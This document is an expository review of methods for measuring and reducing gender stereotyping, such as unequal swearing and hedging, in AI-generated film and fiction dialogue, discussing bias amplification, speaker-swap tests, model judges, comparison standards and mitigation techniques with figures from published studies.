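*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), a study of images, originally defined amplification using men's share of the total, and *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the formula for words. Suppose men swear at 1.5 times women's rate in the corpus and at three times women's rate in the generated dialogue. The speaker-swap test gives both genders the same amount of speech, so men do 75 percent of the swearing in the output. If men and women also speak equally in the corpus, men's share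 rises from 60 to 75 percent. But if men speak twice as many words as women in the corpus, their share there is already 75 percent. The share then stays the same even though the gap in rates has grown, so rates are safer than shares for film dialogue.

When women in the output hardly ever swear, a few extra swear words can change the ratio greatly, and if they never swear, the ratio is infinite. Both rates should therefore appear next to it.

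Amplification is also less certain than either the output ratio or the corpus ratio. Suppose the logarithm of the output ratio has the tripled standard error from before, about 0.35, and the logarithm of the corpus ratio has a standard error of 0.10, calculated by resampling whole films. An apparent doubling would then have an interval from about 1.0 to 4.1, so it could be due to chance.

The corpus and the test scenes must also be comparable. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that an image generator seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance of occupations by 12.6 percentage points. Much of that came from how people write captions. The captions mentioned gender for 68 percent of female mechanics but only 30 percent of male ones, while the prompts never mentioned it. When the researchers used only captions that resembled the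 prompts and had no gender words, the figure fell to 4.4 points.

If the test scenes are all quarrels and the film corpus also includes weddings and business meetings, a larger gender gap in the generated dialogue may come from the quarrels. A fair comparison would use only the quarrels in the corpus.

Measuring amplification also requires the training text. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared women's share of each occupation in the training data of OLMo, a language model whose training data is public, with their share in its output. Outsiders can measure the gap for most commercial models, but not the amplification, because the training data isn't public.

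### Changing "he" to "she" in a message

In an early large test of dialogue systems, *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019) replaced gendered words in Twitter messages, for example changing "he" to "she" or "dad" to "mom". They gave 300,000 pairs of original and altered messages to each of two systems trained on Twitter conversations, one that wrote its own replies and one that chose from 500,000 stored replies. One reply to a message praising a man's laugh called him "the sweetest", but the reply to the same message about a woman called her "kinda evil".

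| Measure | Written replies: male version | Female version | Stored replies: male version | Female version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 0.193% | 0.190% | 3.18% | 2.42% |
| Offensive replies | 36.8% | 40.1% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Strongly positive replies | 2.6% | 2.5% | 11.7% | 10.9% |
| Strongly negative replies | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
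| Family words per 1,000 replies | 21.6 | 35.1 | 137.8 | 146.6 |

The diversity score measures how many different words and word pairs the replies contain relative to their length. The differences in the other rows were all statistically significant, except for career words in the written replies.

With 300,000 pairs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The test also treated every reply as independent, although the low diversity score suggests the first system often repeated itself. If it gave one rude stock reply to thousands of messages, that reply could account for much of the gap.

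Liu and colleagues concluded that women receive more offensive replies, but a message that mentions a woman doesn't necessarily come from one. The test mainly measures how systems talk about men and women, so it can't show whether a female character swears less than a male one.

Later studies still use paired requests, but they test general-purpose language models. Muthukumarana and colleagues also sample several outputs per request and resample by context. Language-model judges, which can compare two texts on many qualities at once, have partly replaced fixed sentiment and offensiveness scores.

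### Separating speaker, listener and subject

Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, built a classifier that labels a text by the gender of the person it is about, the person it addresses, and the person speaking. The first label concerns how people talk about men and women, and the other two concern how people talk in conversation. They trained the classifier on data from eight sources, including Wikipedia, chat and OpenSubtitles.

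They then applied the classifier to texts that people had already marked as offensive or safe. The table gives the share of texts that it labelled masculine, leaving out those it labelled neutral.

| Whose gender | Safe text | Offensive text |
|---|---|---|
| Person spoken about | 81.0% | 70.7% |
| Person addressed | 44.7% | 60.2% |
| Speaker | 42.3% | 65.1% |

Offensive text leaned masculine for both the speaker and the person addressed. For the person spoken about, it shifted towards women, although most of it was still about men. Dinan and colleagues also found that 75 percent of the 20 most frequent words in offensive texts about women were explicitly gendered, sexual or swear words, compared with 25 percent in those about men.

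These figures don't show that men wrote most of the offensive texts, because the classifier inferred the speaker's gender from the words. If it had learned from subtitles and chat to associate swearing with men, it would label offensive text as male speech whoever wrote it.

Dinan and colleagues' test of the classifier doesn't rule this out. They had people rewrite sentences to make the speaker's gender clear, and others rated how confidently a reader would guess it. Their example of a plausible male line was about coming back from football practice. A classifier can do well on such sentences by reproducing people's stereotypes. Their classifier correctly identified the speaker's gender in 72 percent of the rewritten sentences, but in only 58 percent of subtitle lines, where random guessing would get half right.

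Using such labels to measure a gap in swearing would be misleading, because the classifier's errors can hide a gap or create one. Suppose men swear 6 times per thousand words and women 4 times, both speak the same number of words, and the classifier's errors are unrelated to swearing. With 58 percent accuracy, the "male" lines would contain 5.16 swear words per thousand and the "female" lines 4.84, shrinking the ratio from 1.5 to 1.07. But if the classifier labelled every line with a swear word as male, women would appear never to swear.

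Dinan and colleagues also trained a generator on 250,000 Reddit comments that the classifier had labelled, so the stereotype could pass from the classifier into new dialogue. When they requested a feminine speaker, the generator produced "Awwww, that sounds wonderful", and when they requested a masculine one, it produced "You can do it bro!"

The division into speaker, listener and subject is still useful, but the classifier is less so because recent studies often use general-purpose language models to make such judgments. In a speaker-swap test, the researcher sets the speaker's gender, so there is no need to guess it.

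### What word lists miss

Counting words is quick and easy to check, but a word's meaning depends on its context. "I think" can soften a claim or state a firm belief. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "bag", which is an insult to a woman in "old bag" but harmless almost everywhere else. A word list also can't detect a character who gives way in every argument but never uses a hedge.

Muthukumarana and colleagues checked their lists against three people's judgments of 50 pairs of stories. The counts correlated with the judgments at 0.67 for communion, but only at 0.25 for agency and 0.04 for ability, and neither of these lower figures was clearly different from zero. The lists therefore measured warmth fairly well but were little use for judging which child's story had the bolder hero.

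A short word list can fail because it has too few matches. The career list had only eight words. They were about twice as frequent in stories for sons, but they appeared only 320 times in nearly 63,000 stories.

### Can a language model be the judge?

A language-model judge can take context into account, but its answers may depend on how the question is worded. In their study of *Barbie*, Luo and colleagues used four prompts to have GPT-3.5 sort the same 843 nouns from the script into "Barbie tone" and "Ken tone". Without further guidance, the model put 840 of them under Barbie. It put 335 there when the prompt referred to common gender stereotypes, 561 when the prompt referred to the film, and 451 when the prompt referred to a linguistic theory of masculine and feminine speech.

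Pauli and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly. A second model from another company produced a similar pattern (correlation 0.85) across the 19 qualities they measured in persuasive messages. Replacing gendered words with neutral ones barely changed the results, which makes it less likely that the judge was reacting to words like "man" and "woman". Human readers also found the messages to women warmer and those to men more assertive.

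Language-model judges seem less reliable on individual texts. Muthukumarana and colleagues had a language model, GPT Astra-6, assess the same 50 pairs as their human reviewers. Its agreement with them was between 0.18 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the reviewers agreed well with one another. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) reports better results on simpler questions, such as which character has the higher status. Two judges matched the majority view of four people on 69 to 86 percent of 100 stories.

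These results are compatible because random errors on individual pairs can cancel out in an average over hundreds. A judge may therefore find the right overall direction and still be unreliable on any one scene. Averaging doesn't remove errors that always favour one side, so a study needs human ratings of at least a sample of the pairs.

People may also disagree for good reasons about whether a line is stereotyped. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that model judges tend to agree with each other more than people do, which can hide such disagreement. Results also depend on what people are asked. In their study of fictional Indian workers, Kumar and colleagues asked annotators which of two texts stereotyped more and deliberately left out the option "neither", so the answers can rank the texts but can't show that both are free of stereotypes.

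### More than two labels

Most of these tests compare only men and women. Dinan and colleagues added a neutral category, but it groups nonbinary people with characters such as a magic tree, so it isn't useful for measuring how a model writes nonbinary characters. The 0-to-6 scale that Fadaei and colleagues used for masculine and feminine style allows finer distinctions, but it measures how a character talks rather than the character's identity.

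A speaker-swap test can include a nonbinary character and one whose gender the prompt doesn't specify. The unspecified character also helps to explain a gap between men and women. For example, men might swear 3 times per thousand words and women once. If unspecified characters also swear 3 times, the model has toned down the women's speech. If they swear once, it has made the men's coarser.

### Why short tests are a poor substitute

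Association tests, such as the one Bertsch and colleagues used on their film models, need no generated dialogue and take little computation. But their scores often don't predict what a system does. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found a positive relationship between a word association test and bias in practical tasks only in very restricted settings. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found strong correlations for some association measures and weak ones for others.

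Tests that use a model's answers instead of its embeddings can fail in the same way. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short tests of occupational stereotypes with bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short measures. It was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on longer texts, where three would be expected by chance. Three models is a small sample, but results also differed from one longer task to another. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may therefore still write stereotyped film scenes.

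The type of question can change the result even for a single model. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI tested seven models for nine kinds of bias, including gender, in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026). When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose which person should get a position or resource, it refused 23 percent of the time, and all its remaining answers were stereotyped. When it completed sentences, it refused 2 percent of the time and 57 percent of its answers were stereotyped. This example runs counter to the paper's summary, which states that models resist stereotypes on direct questions and reproduce them on indirect ones.

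If a model in a speaker-swap test refuses to write an angry scene for a woman more often than for a man, the remaining scenes for women and men are not comparable. The researcher should report refusals by gender and compare only scenes that the model wrote for both genders.

### What should the result be compared with?

Even a perfect measurement doesn't settle whether a gap is a problem. People judge it by at least four standards.

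The case for equal speech is that if two prompts differ only in the speaker's gender, any consistent difference in the lines must come from an assumption about gender. Muthukumarana and colleagues similarly hold that when a child's interests are unknown, changing the child's gender shouldn't limit the roles and activities in a children's story. Dinan and colleagues likewise describe an ideal world in which texts about different genders hardly differ apart from names, pronouns and similar words.

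Some differences between men's and women's dialogue seem reasonable, however. For example, a woman who has just learned that she is pregnant should be able to say so, even if the man in the matching scene can't. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier work, including *Queens are Powerful too*, for treating reasonable differences as bias. But under their own definition, a system is unfair whenever its average scores differ, so they make no allowance for such differences either.

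Real conversation is a better standard when dialogue has to be believable, as in a program that trains police officers to calm people down. If men in that setting really do swear more, making everyone swear equally would prepare the officers badly. Choosing which recordings to use is difficult because the gap in swearing differs between countries and decades and depends on who is listening. Copying real speech would also reproduce the effects of whatever social pressure makes women swear less.

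Fidelity to the source is a suitable standard for a writer who wants new scenes for an existing series, or for a researcher who wants to know what the model itself has added. Amplification directly measures how much the model adds to the stereotyping in its source. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that this measure doesn't depend on any view about whether groups should be equal. A model that faithfully copies very sexist scripts therefore passes.

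The case for measuring dialogue against the writer's intention is strongest in fiction, where characters are supposed to differ. *Barbie* uses gendered speech deliberately, and a model that made its men and women talk alike would ruin the joke. A researcher can test whether a model meets this standard by giving male and female characters the same description and checking whether their lines follow it equally well. But many requests don't specify how a character should talk, so a developer could defend almost any stereotype by claiming that the writer might have wanted it.

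Suppose two models write the scene about the escaped suspect many times, with the captain named either James or Susan. The film corpus has rates of 6 and 4 swear words per thousand words, as before. The writer describes the captain as swearing more than the other officers, who average 2.2.

| Standard | First model: James 3, Susan 2 | Second model: James 2.5, Susan 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speech | Fails, because James swears 1.5 times as often | Passes |
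| Gap in British conversation in the 2010s (1.7) | Passes, because the gap is close to the real one | Fails, because there is no gap |
| Gap in the film corpus (1.5) | Passes, with an amplification of 1 | Fails, with an amplification of 0.67 |
| Writer's description | Fails for Susan, who swears less than the other officers | Passes |

The last row would change if the brief were different. For example, a writer parodying 1950s police films might want James to swear and Susan to say "goodness", and would reject both models.

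Equal speech is the most sensible default for a speaker-swap test without such instructions. The scene already fixes the situation and the personality, so a remaining gap between men and women fits the definition of gender stereotyping. The other standards suit particular uses better, and readers can apply whichever one they need if a study publishes separate rates for men and women.

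## What reduces gender stereotyping in generated dialogue, and at what cost?

Nobody seems to have shown that any method makes a model's male and female characters swear, hedge or apologise at the same rate. Published methods mostly address related problems, such as how often a model mentions men and women, how it replies to a message about a woman, or how active female characters are in narration. They change the training data, the training procedure, the choice of words during generation, or the finished text.

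### Rebalancing a fantasy game

The founding study is *Queens are Powerful too*, which Emily Dinan, Angela Fan and colleagues at Facebook published in 2019. They worked with LIGHT, a text adventure game set in a fantasy world, not with film. Crowdworkers wrote a short description of each character, then played the characters in pairs to produce the dialogue.

Of the 417 LIGHT characters with a clear gender, 258 were male and 159 female, and the descriptions mentioned men almost three times as often as women. One character, called only "wife", spends her days cooking and cleaning, and when a merchant arrives, she talks mostly about the dust. Male words made up 73 percent of the gendered words (such as "king", "she" and "father") in LIGHT's dialogue, the highest share among the six datasets the researchers compared.

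The first of three remedies tried was counterfactual data augmentation, in which a program used a word list to make gender-swapped copies of the dialogues. This can produce bad grammar, since "her" sometimes corresponds to "him" and sometimes to "his". The list also lacked "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT.

The second remedy was to add new material. Annotators rewrote each gendered description by hand for the other gender, turning a king into a queen, for example. Other workers invented characters after reading examples such as a woman who explores unknown lands. The researchers asked for strong and diverse characters, but the workers still created three times as many men as women, and the researchers discarded the male characters. The work produced 2,629 new descriptions and 507 new dialogues, which added about 6 percent to the original dialogue.

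The third remedy was a control label. Before training, a program sorted the replies into four groups: those with no gendered words, only male ones, only female ones, or both. It then attached each reply's group label to the conversation before it. The model learned which kind of reply goes with each label, so a user could later choose the kind of reply by choosing its label.

### What the labels changed

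The researchers trained a baseline model on the original dialogue, one model with each of the three remedies, and one with all three combined. The middle column of the table covers only test cases where the human reply contained both male and female words. The last column covers all test cases and scores the word overlap between the model's reply and the human one from 0 to 100.

| Source of the replies | Male share of gendered words | Word overlap with human replies |
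|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 50.7% | – |
| Baseline | 80.1% | 11.4 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 58.0% | 11.6 |
| New characters and dialogue | 86.5% | 10.4 |
| Control labels | 45.9% | 11.4 |
| All three | 50.9% | 12.0 |

The contrast between 80 and 51 percent overstates how much the baseline amplified the imbalance. It comes from replies with both male and female words, which are naturally close to balanced and made up less than 5 percent of the test. If replies in the four groups were about equally long, 88 percent of the baseline's gendered words were male across the whole test, compared with 74 percent of the human writers', a gap of about 14 points instead of 29.

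By the same calculation, the male share for the combined model was 75 percent, so the labels only brought the model back to LIGHT's own imbalance. The labels also came from the human replies in the test, which a real game wouldn't have.

The researchers therefore also tried using one label throughout. With the "both" label, about half of the gendered words were male, but word overlap dropped to 9.8. Gendered words made up more than 9 percent of the text, a higher share than in even the most gendered group of human replies. With the "no gendered words" label, overlap stayed at 11.6, so avoiding gendered words had little effect on overlap, while balancing them lowered it more.

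Human judges then compared conversations with the baseline and with the combined model, which was given the "no gendered words" label. They found the combined model's gender harder to guess and the two models equally engaging. But avoiding words like "king" when describing itself would make a model's gender harder to guess even if its style stayed the same.

None of the remedies was designed to change how characters speak. "Move your damn car" and "Sorry, could you maybe move your car?" contain no gendered words, so both would get the same label. A model could follow the labels perfectly and still give the first line to every man and the second to every woman.

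Instructions in ordinary language have largely replaced control labels because current models can follow them without special training. Counterfactual data augmentation is still used, for example in Trhlik and colleagues' small models.

### Training against prejudice

In adversarial training, one network produces text, a second checks it for a particular feature, and the first learns to make that detection fail. *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to chatbots that answer a single message. The aim is to remove prejudice but keep sensible gender differences, so that a chatbot doesn't write "he gave birth to a baby".

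The researchers first collected sentences about men or women that contained no insults, strong emotion, or words about careers or family. A network then learned from these sentences to split a sentence into two lists of numbers, one for acceptable gender clues such as "actress" and one for everything else. While the chatbot trained, one detector predicted from the second list whether the conversation was about a man or a woman. The training rewarded replies that made this detector fail, as well as replies from which another detector could predict the gender correctly using the acceptable clues.

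A dialogue model trained in the ordinary way on Twitter conversations gave offensive replies to 17.5 percent of messages about men and 22.3 percent of the same messages reworded to be about women. Adversarial training reduced these figures to 12.8 and 13.3 percent. Training with gender-swapped copies of the data also narrowed the gap, but it raised the figures to 30.8 and 32.1 percent. On a second dataset, Reddit users' conversations about films, the swapped copies widened the gap. Another method pulled together the embeddings of words like "he" and "she". It closed every gap by making the model give nearly the same replies to both versions of a message.

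The adversarially trained chatbot used more varied words than the original, but it also avoided whole subjects. Family words in its replies to messages about women fell from about 150 to 4 per 1,000 replies. Strongly positive replies to messages about men fell from 12.2 to 3.3 percent. When told that a poor girl was sick, the chatbot said "she is a beautiful woman" twice in one sentence. When told the same about a boy, it called him "a very handsome man". The system allowed both replies because it treated "beautiful" and "handsome" as acceptable clues to gender.

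Developers now usually adapt a general-purpose model with preference training, which shows it pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common version, direct preference optimization, to train a model to rewrite biased sentences while keeping their meaning. Let *y*⁺ be the better rewrite and *y*⁻ the worse one. Let *π* be the model in training and *π*₀ a fixed copy from before. The usual training penalty is

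$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the start both ratios are 1 and the penalty is 0.69. If the better rewrite becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the penalty falls to 0.63 when *β* is 0.1.

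Training on preference pairs works best when a reader can see from a single sentence that it is biased. Stereotyped speech is harder to correct this way, because a woman apologising once is not biased in itself. If the preferred line in each pair is always the politer one, the model learns to make every character politer. To teach equal treatment, the pairs would have to come from matched scenes, so that the model learns to give James and Susan similar lines in the same situation.

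*Acmite* (2026) is a training method in which a language model audits answers one at a time and either keeps or rewrites them. According to examples in its instructions, the auditor should keep a female engineer if the task asked for one and the text shows her leading on the basis of evidence, but should rewrite a scene with a rational male leader and an emotional female assistant as a collaborative discussion without genders. That rewrite removes the stereotype, but also the characters' genders and their difference in rank.

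### Steering a model as it writes

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, left the model unchanged and adjusted its word probabilities during generation. At each step their program calculates the probability of every possible next word twice. The second time, it puts a sentence in front of the text stating that what follows contains, for example, swear words. Words that become more likely are suspect, and the program makes them less likely in the real output. If *p* is a word's normal probability and *p*ₛ its probability after the added sentence, the program multiplies *p* by

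$$e^{-\lambda\,(p_s-p)}\quad\text{whenever }p_s>p$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A larger *λ* means a stronger penalty.

Schick and colleagues tested this adjustment on gender with pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored the more stereotyped sentence higher in 58.4 percent of the gender pairs before the adjustment and 54.2 percent after it. A score of 50 percent would mean no preference. The smaller BERT model went from 58.0 to 51.9 percent. The models only compared ready-made sentences, so the test doesn't measure stereotyping in generated speech.

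In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Dialogue Generation*, Lau (2021) combined this method with the four control labels from the LIGHT study to fine-tune Blender, a small Facebook chatbot. With the "no gendered words" label, the share of replies containing male words fell from 7.9 to 1.4 percent, and the share containing female words from 5.3 to 2.1 percent.

Lau then gave the chatbots sexist tweets and used a classifier to label whether their replies agreed. The original Blender agreed with 20.6 percent of the tweets, and the fine-tuned chatbot agreed with 43.8 percent. Self-debiasing lowered the fine-tuned chatbot's agreement to 34.9 percent. If the classifier is right, fine-tuning on gendered words more than doubled the chatbot's agreement with sexism, and self-debiasing undid less than half of the increase. Self-debiasing very slightly raised the original Blender's agreement.

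Schick and colleagues chose their indirect method partly because models at the time handled negation badly. They also noted that saying a text isn't racist makes people expect it to be about racism in some way. Current models handle negation far better, so most users can just ask for dialogue without stereotypes. The request may still draw attention to the stereotype, for example by leading the model to write a heroine who keeps proving how tough she is.

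*Auto-Search and Refinement* (2025) found that hand-written instructions to suppress gender bias lowered the quality of a model's answers. It proposes searching automatically for better instructions, guided by examples of preferred answers. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models.

*From Individuals to Interactions* is the most relevant test of instructions for fiction. It had six models write profiles of a man and a woman and then a story about them. Gender gaps in warmth were larger when the two appeared together than when each appeared alone, so a fix that works on single characters may fail in a scene. The researchers tested an instruction to be fair and a second pass in which the model criticised and revised its own story. Both reduced gaps in the profiles and in how the story framed the characters. Gaps in agency and emotional expression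 were harder to reduce, and these probably matter more for how characters talk.

Another option is to change a model's internal activity, but this has not worked in this setting so far. Muthukumarana and colleagues could tell from the internal activity of a small Llama model whether a bedtime story was for a son or a daughter. At three depths in the network, they replaced part of that activity with the activity from the matching request for the other gender. This had no more detectable effect on the stories than random changes of the same size, so a gender signal that researchers can read does not necessarily shape the text.

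### Rewriting the finished text

*POWERTRANSFORMER* (2020) describes a program that rewrites a sentence to make a character more or less active. For example, "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" becomes "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor". The program uses a list of verbs rated by how much each one suggests that a person acts on purpose. During training, the program hid these verbs and learned to fill the gaps to match a requested level of activity. It also learned from paraphrases of film and television subtitles. When writing, it raised the probability of verbs at the requested level.

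The program reached the requested level in 86 percent of test sentences that had to change direction. But a verb often describes what happens as well as how the writer presents it. "Allie was failing science class" became "Allie was taking science class", which removed her problem. Clint, who had paused on a trail, began walking down it. A screenwriter may need Allie to fail to set up the next scene.

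The researchers then applied the program to 767 film scripts. They used only the narration, so the study doesn't measure how characters speak. In the original scripts, the narration used more active verbs for men than for women, after adjusting for how much text described each. The researchers rewrote only the sentences about women.

The rewriting reversed the gap instead of closing it. The coefficient linking activity with male characters went from 1.2 in the original scripts to -62.6, where zero would mean no difference. A value that extreme probably means activity alone now separated nearly all the women from the men. The researchers called the reversal a success, but by the standard of equal treatment it is a large overcorrection. They could have rewritten sentences about both genders towards a common level of activity, or stopped once the women reached the men's average.

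General-purpose language models can now do this kind of rewriting on request, without a verb list. Examples include the self-revision in *From Individuals to Interactions* and the preference-trained rewriter of 2025. Neither study edits characters' spoken lines in film scripts, where a rewrite also has to preserve jokes, accents and what each character knows.

### Swearing needs its own remedy

Neither swapping "he" and "she" nor using a label for gendered words changes the swearing in dialogue. The simplest tool that does is a list of forbidden words. Schick and colleagues tested a list of 403 words on GPT-2, using prompts chosen to provoke offensive text. An automatic rater detected profanity in 53.5 percent of the continuations without the list and 34.8 percent with it. Self-debiasing reduced the figure to 39.1 percent at a mild setting and 24.6 percent at the strongest.

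The rater was probably too strict. On a sample of 100 prompts, it flagged profanity about one and a half times as often as people did in text generated without self-debiasing. People also saw profanity fall with self-debiasing, from 37 to 20 percent, and found the text no less fluent.

Word lists can block harmless text too. This one contains "sex" and "nudity", along with phrases such as "tied up", which a kidnapping scene might need. It also stops characters from swearing when nearly anyone would.

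None of these tests separated speakers by gender. A filter that removes half of everyone's swear words leaves the ratio between men and women unchanged. Self-debiasing could change the ratio in either direction, because its penalty depends on how many percentage points a word gains from the added sentence. Suppose men use the only swear word 2 percent of the time, women use it 1 percent of the time, and the added sentence triples both probabilities. The word then gains 4 points for men and 2 for women, so the penalties differ.

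| Method | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 1.00% | 2.0 |
| Filter that removes half | 1.00% | 0.50% | 2.0 |
| Self-debiasing, *λ* = 10 | 1.35% | 0.82% | 1.6 |
| Self-debiasing, *λ* = 50 | 0.28% | 0.37% | 0.7 |

At the stronger setting, women swear more than men, although both swear much less than before. If the added sentence instead raised both probabilities to 10 percent, men would swear more than three times as often as women at the same setting. A developer who checks only the total amount of swearing would miss both effects.

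To close the gap, a developer has to choose a target rate for both genders. If men swear four times per thousand words and women twice, either toning down the men's lines or coarsening the women's would equalize the rates, but the resulting scripts would be very different. The right level depends on the standard of comparison and on the story. For a single script, it makes more sense to decide how much each character swears than to set a rate for each gender.

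### Balanced data, better descriptions or a writer's revision

Of these three approaches, only balanced data changes what a model writes when the user gives no guidance. It requires access to the model's training, and the data must be balanced on the feature it is meant to change. The new dialogue for LIGHT added strong female characters but did not by itself lower the male share of gendered words in the replies shown in the table. Balancing how characters speak would require mirrored scripts that swap the speakers' genders, not just the pronouns.

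Rewording a character's description takes little effort and can have a large effect. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a language model wrote essays based on biographies of men and women, 400 for each gender and prompt. With a neutral prompt, 61 percent of the sentences about men and 59 percent of those about women showed the person taking action, and chance could explain the difference. A deliberately biased prompt left the men's figure almost unchanged but lowered the women's by about 1.7 standard deviations. A few careless words about a heroine may therefore do more harm than the model's defaults, though the study tested essays rather than dialogue.

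Personality descriptions can introduce gendered language too, but Masoudian and colleagues found that mixing stereotypically masculine and feminine traits could offset this in the children's stories they studied. Describing a captain as both assertive and empathetic might therefore produce less gendered language than describing her only as empathetic. Describing behaviour leaves even less for the model to fill in. For example, "She gives orders and doesn't explain them" is harder to turn into a stereotype than "she is a strong woman".

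Writers could also leave out the characters' gender at first, by asking for a scene between "the captain" and "the driver" and adding names and pronouns afterwards. The captain's lines then couldn't depend on whether the writer later chose James or Susan. They might still sound male, since many readers associate "captain" with men and the model probably does too. The method also fails when gender matters to the plot. It seems untested on film dialogue.

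A writer who revises the lines can judge whether an apology suits the moment, which a word list can't do. But the writer works on one scene at a time, and five apologies by women may each seem reasonable even if no man in the script ever apologises. Counting speech markers for each character across the whole script would show the writer which lines to reconsider.

No study seems to compare these approaches on the same scenes. For one script, a good description followed by revision seems better, because it requires few resources and leaves the decisions to the writer. Balanced data makes more sense for a company whose model will write thousands of characters that nobody revises.

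### When neutral characters replace women

Attempts to avoid stereotypes can change which characters appear and how complex they are. When Kazemi and colleagues asked for balanced casting, most models produced more women than men. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, GPT-4o made the woman the main character in about 63 or 73 percent of the stories with a clear lead, depending on which language model judged them. The judges also found more men than women who had both strengths and weaknesses. This suggests that a leading role doesn't guarantee a rounded character, but the difference was tiny, and the study can't show whether safety training caused it.

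In their study of talking animals, Finkley and colleagues argue that models avoid bias by avoiding gender, and that this mostly removes female characters. Only one of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal. The models called nearly all neutral characters "it" or repeated a phrase such as "the pig", so neutrality did not add nonbinary characters either.

The fairest comparison with people uses only the stories set at a river, because the human participants all received that setting.

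| Gender of the animal | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or not stated | 46.7% | 65.6% |
| Male | 39.8% | 31.6% |
| Female | 13.4% | 2.8% |

The models wrote about a fifth fewer male animals than people did, and almost four fifths fewer female ones. Across all settings, only 8 of 3,400 bears were female, and cats made up more than half of female animals.

Finkley and colleagues suspect that companies trained the models to prefer neutral language, but they had no versions from before such training to compare. Differences between the models also complicate the argument that neutrality itself removed the female characters, since one would then expect the most neutral model to choose female least often. OLMo3 was the most neutral, at 85 percent of its stories, but when it gave an animal a gender, it chose female 22 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent for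 people. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and chose female less than 3 percent of the time.

Neutral wording may therefore hide a preference for male characters more than it creates one. Finkley and colleagues recommend that developers train models to distribute genders more evenly instead of avoiding gender. This would put more female characters into stories, but their dialogue could still be stereotyped. For example, a model could make half of its bears female and still write all of those females as apologetic.
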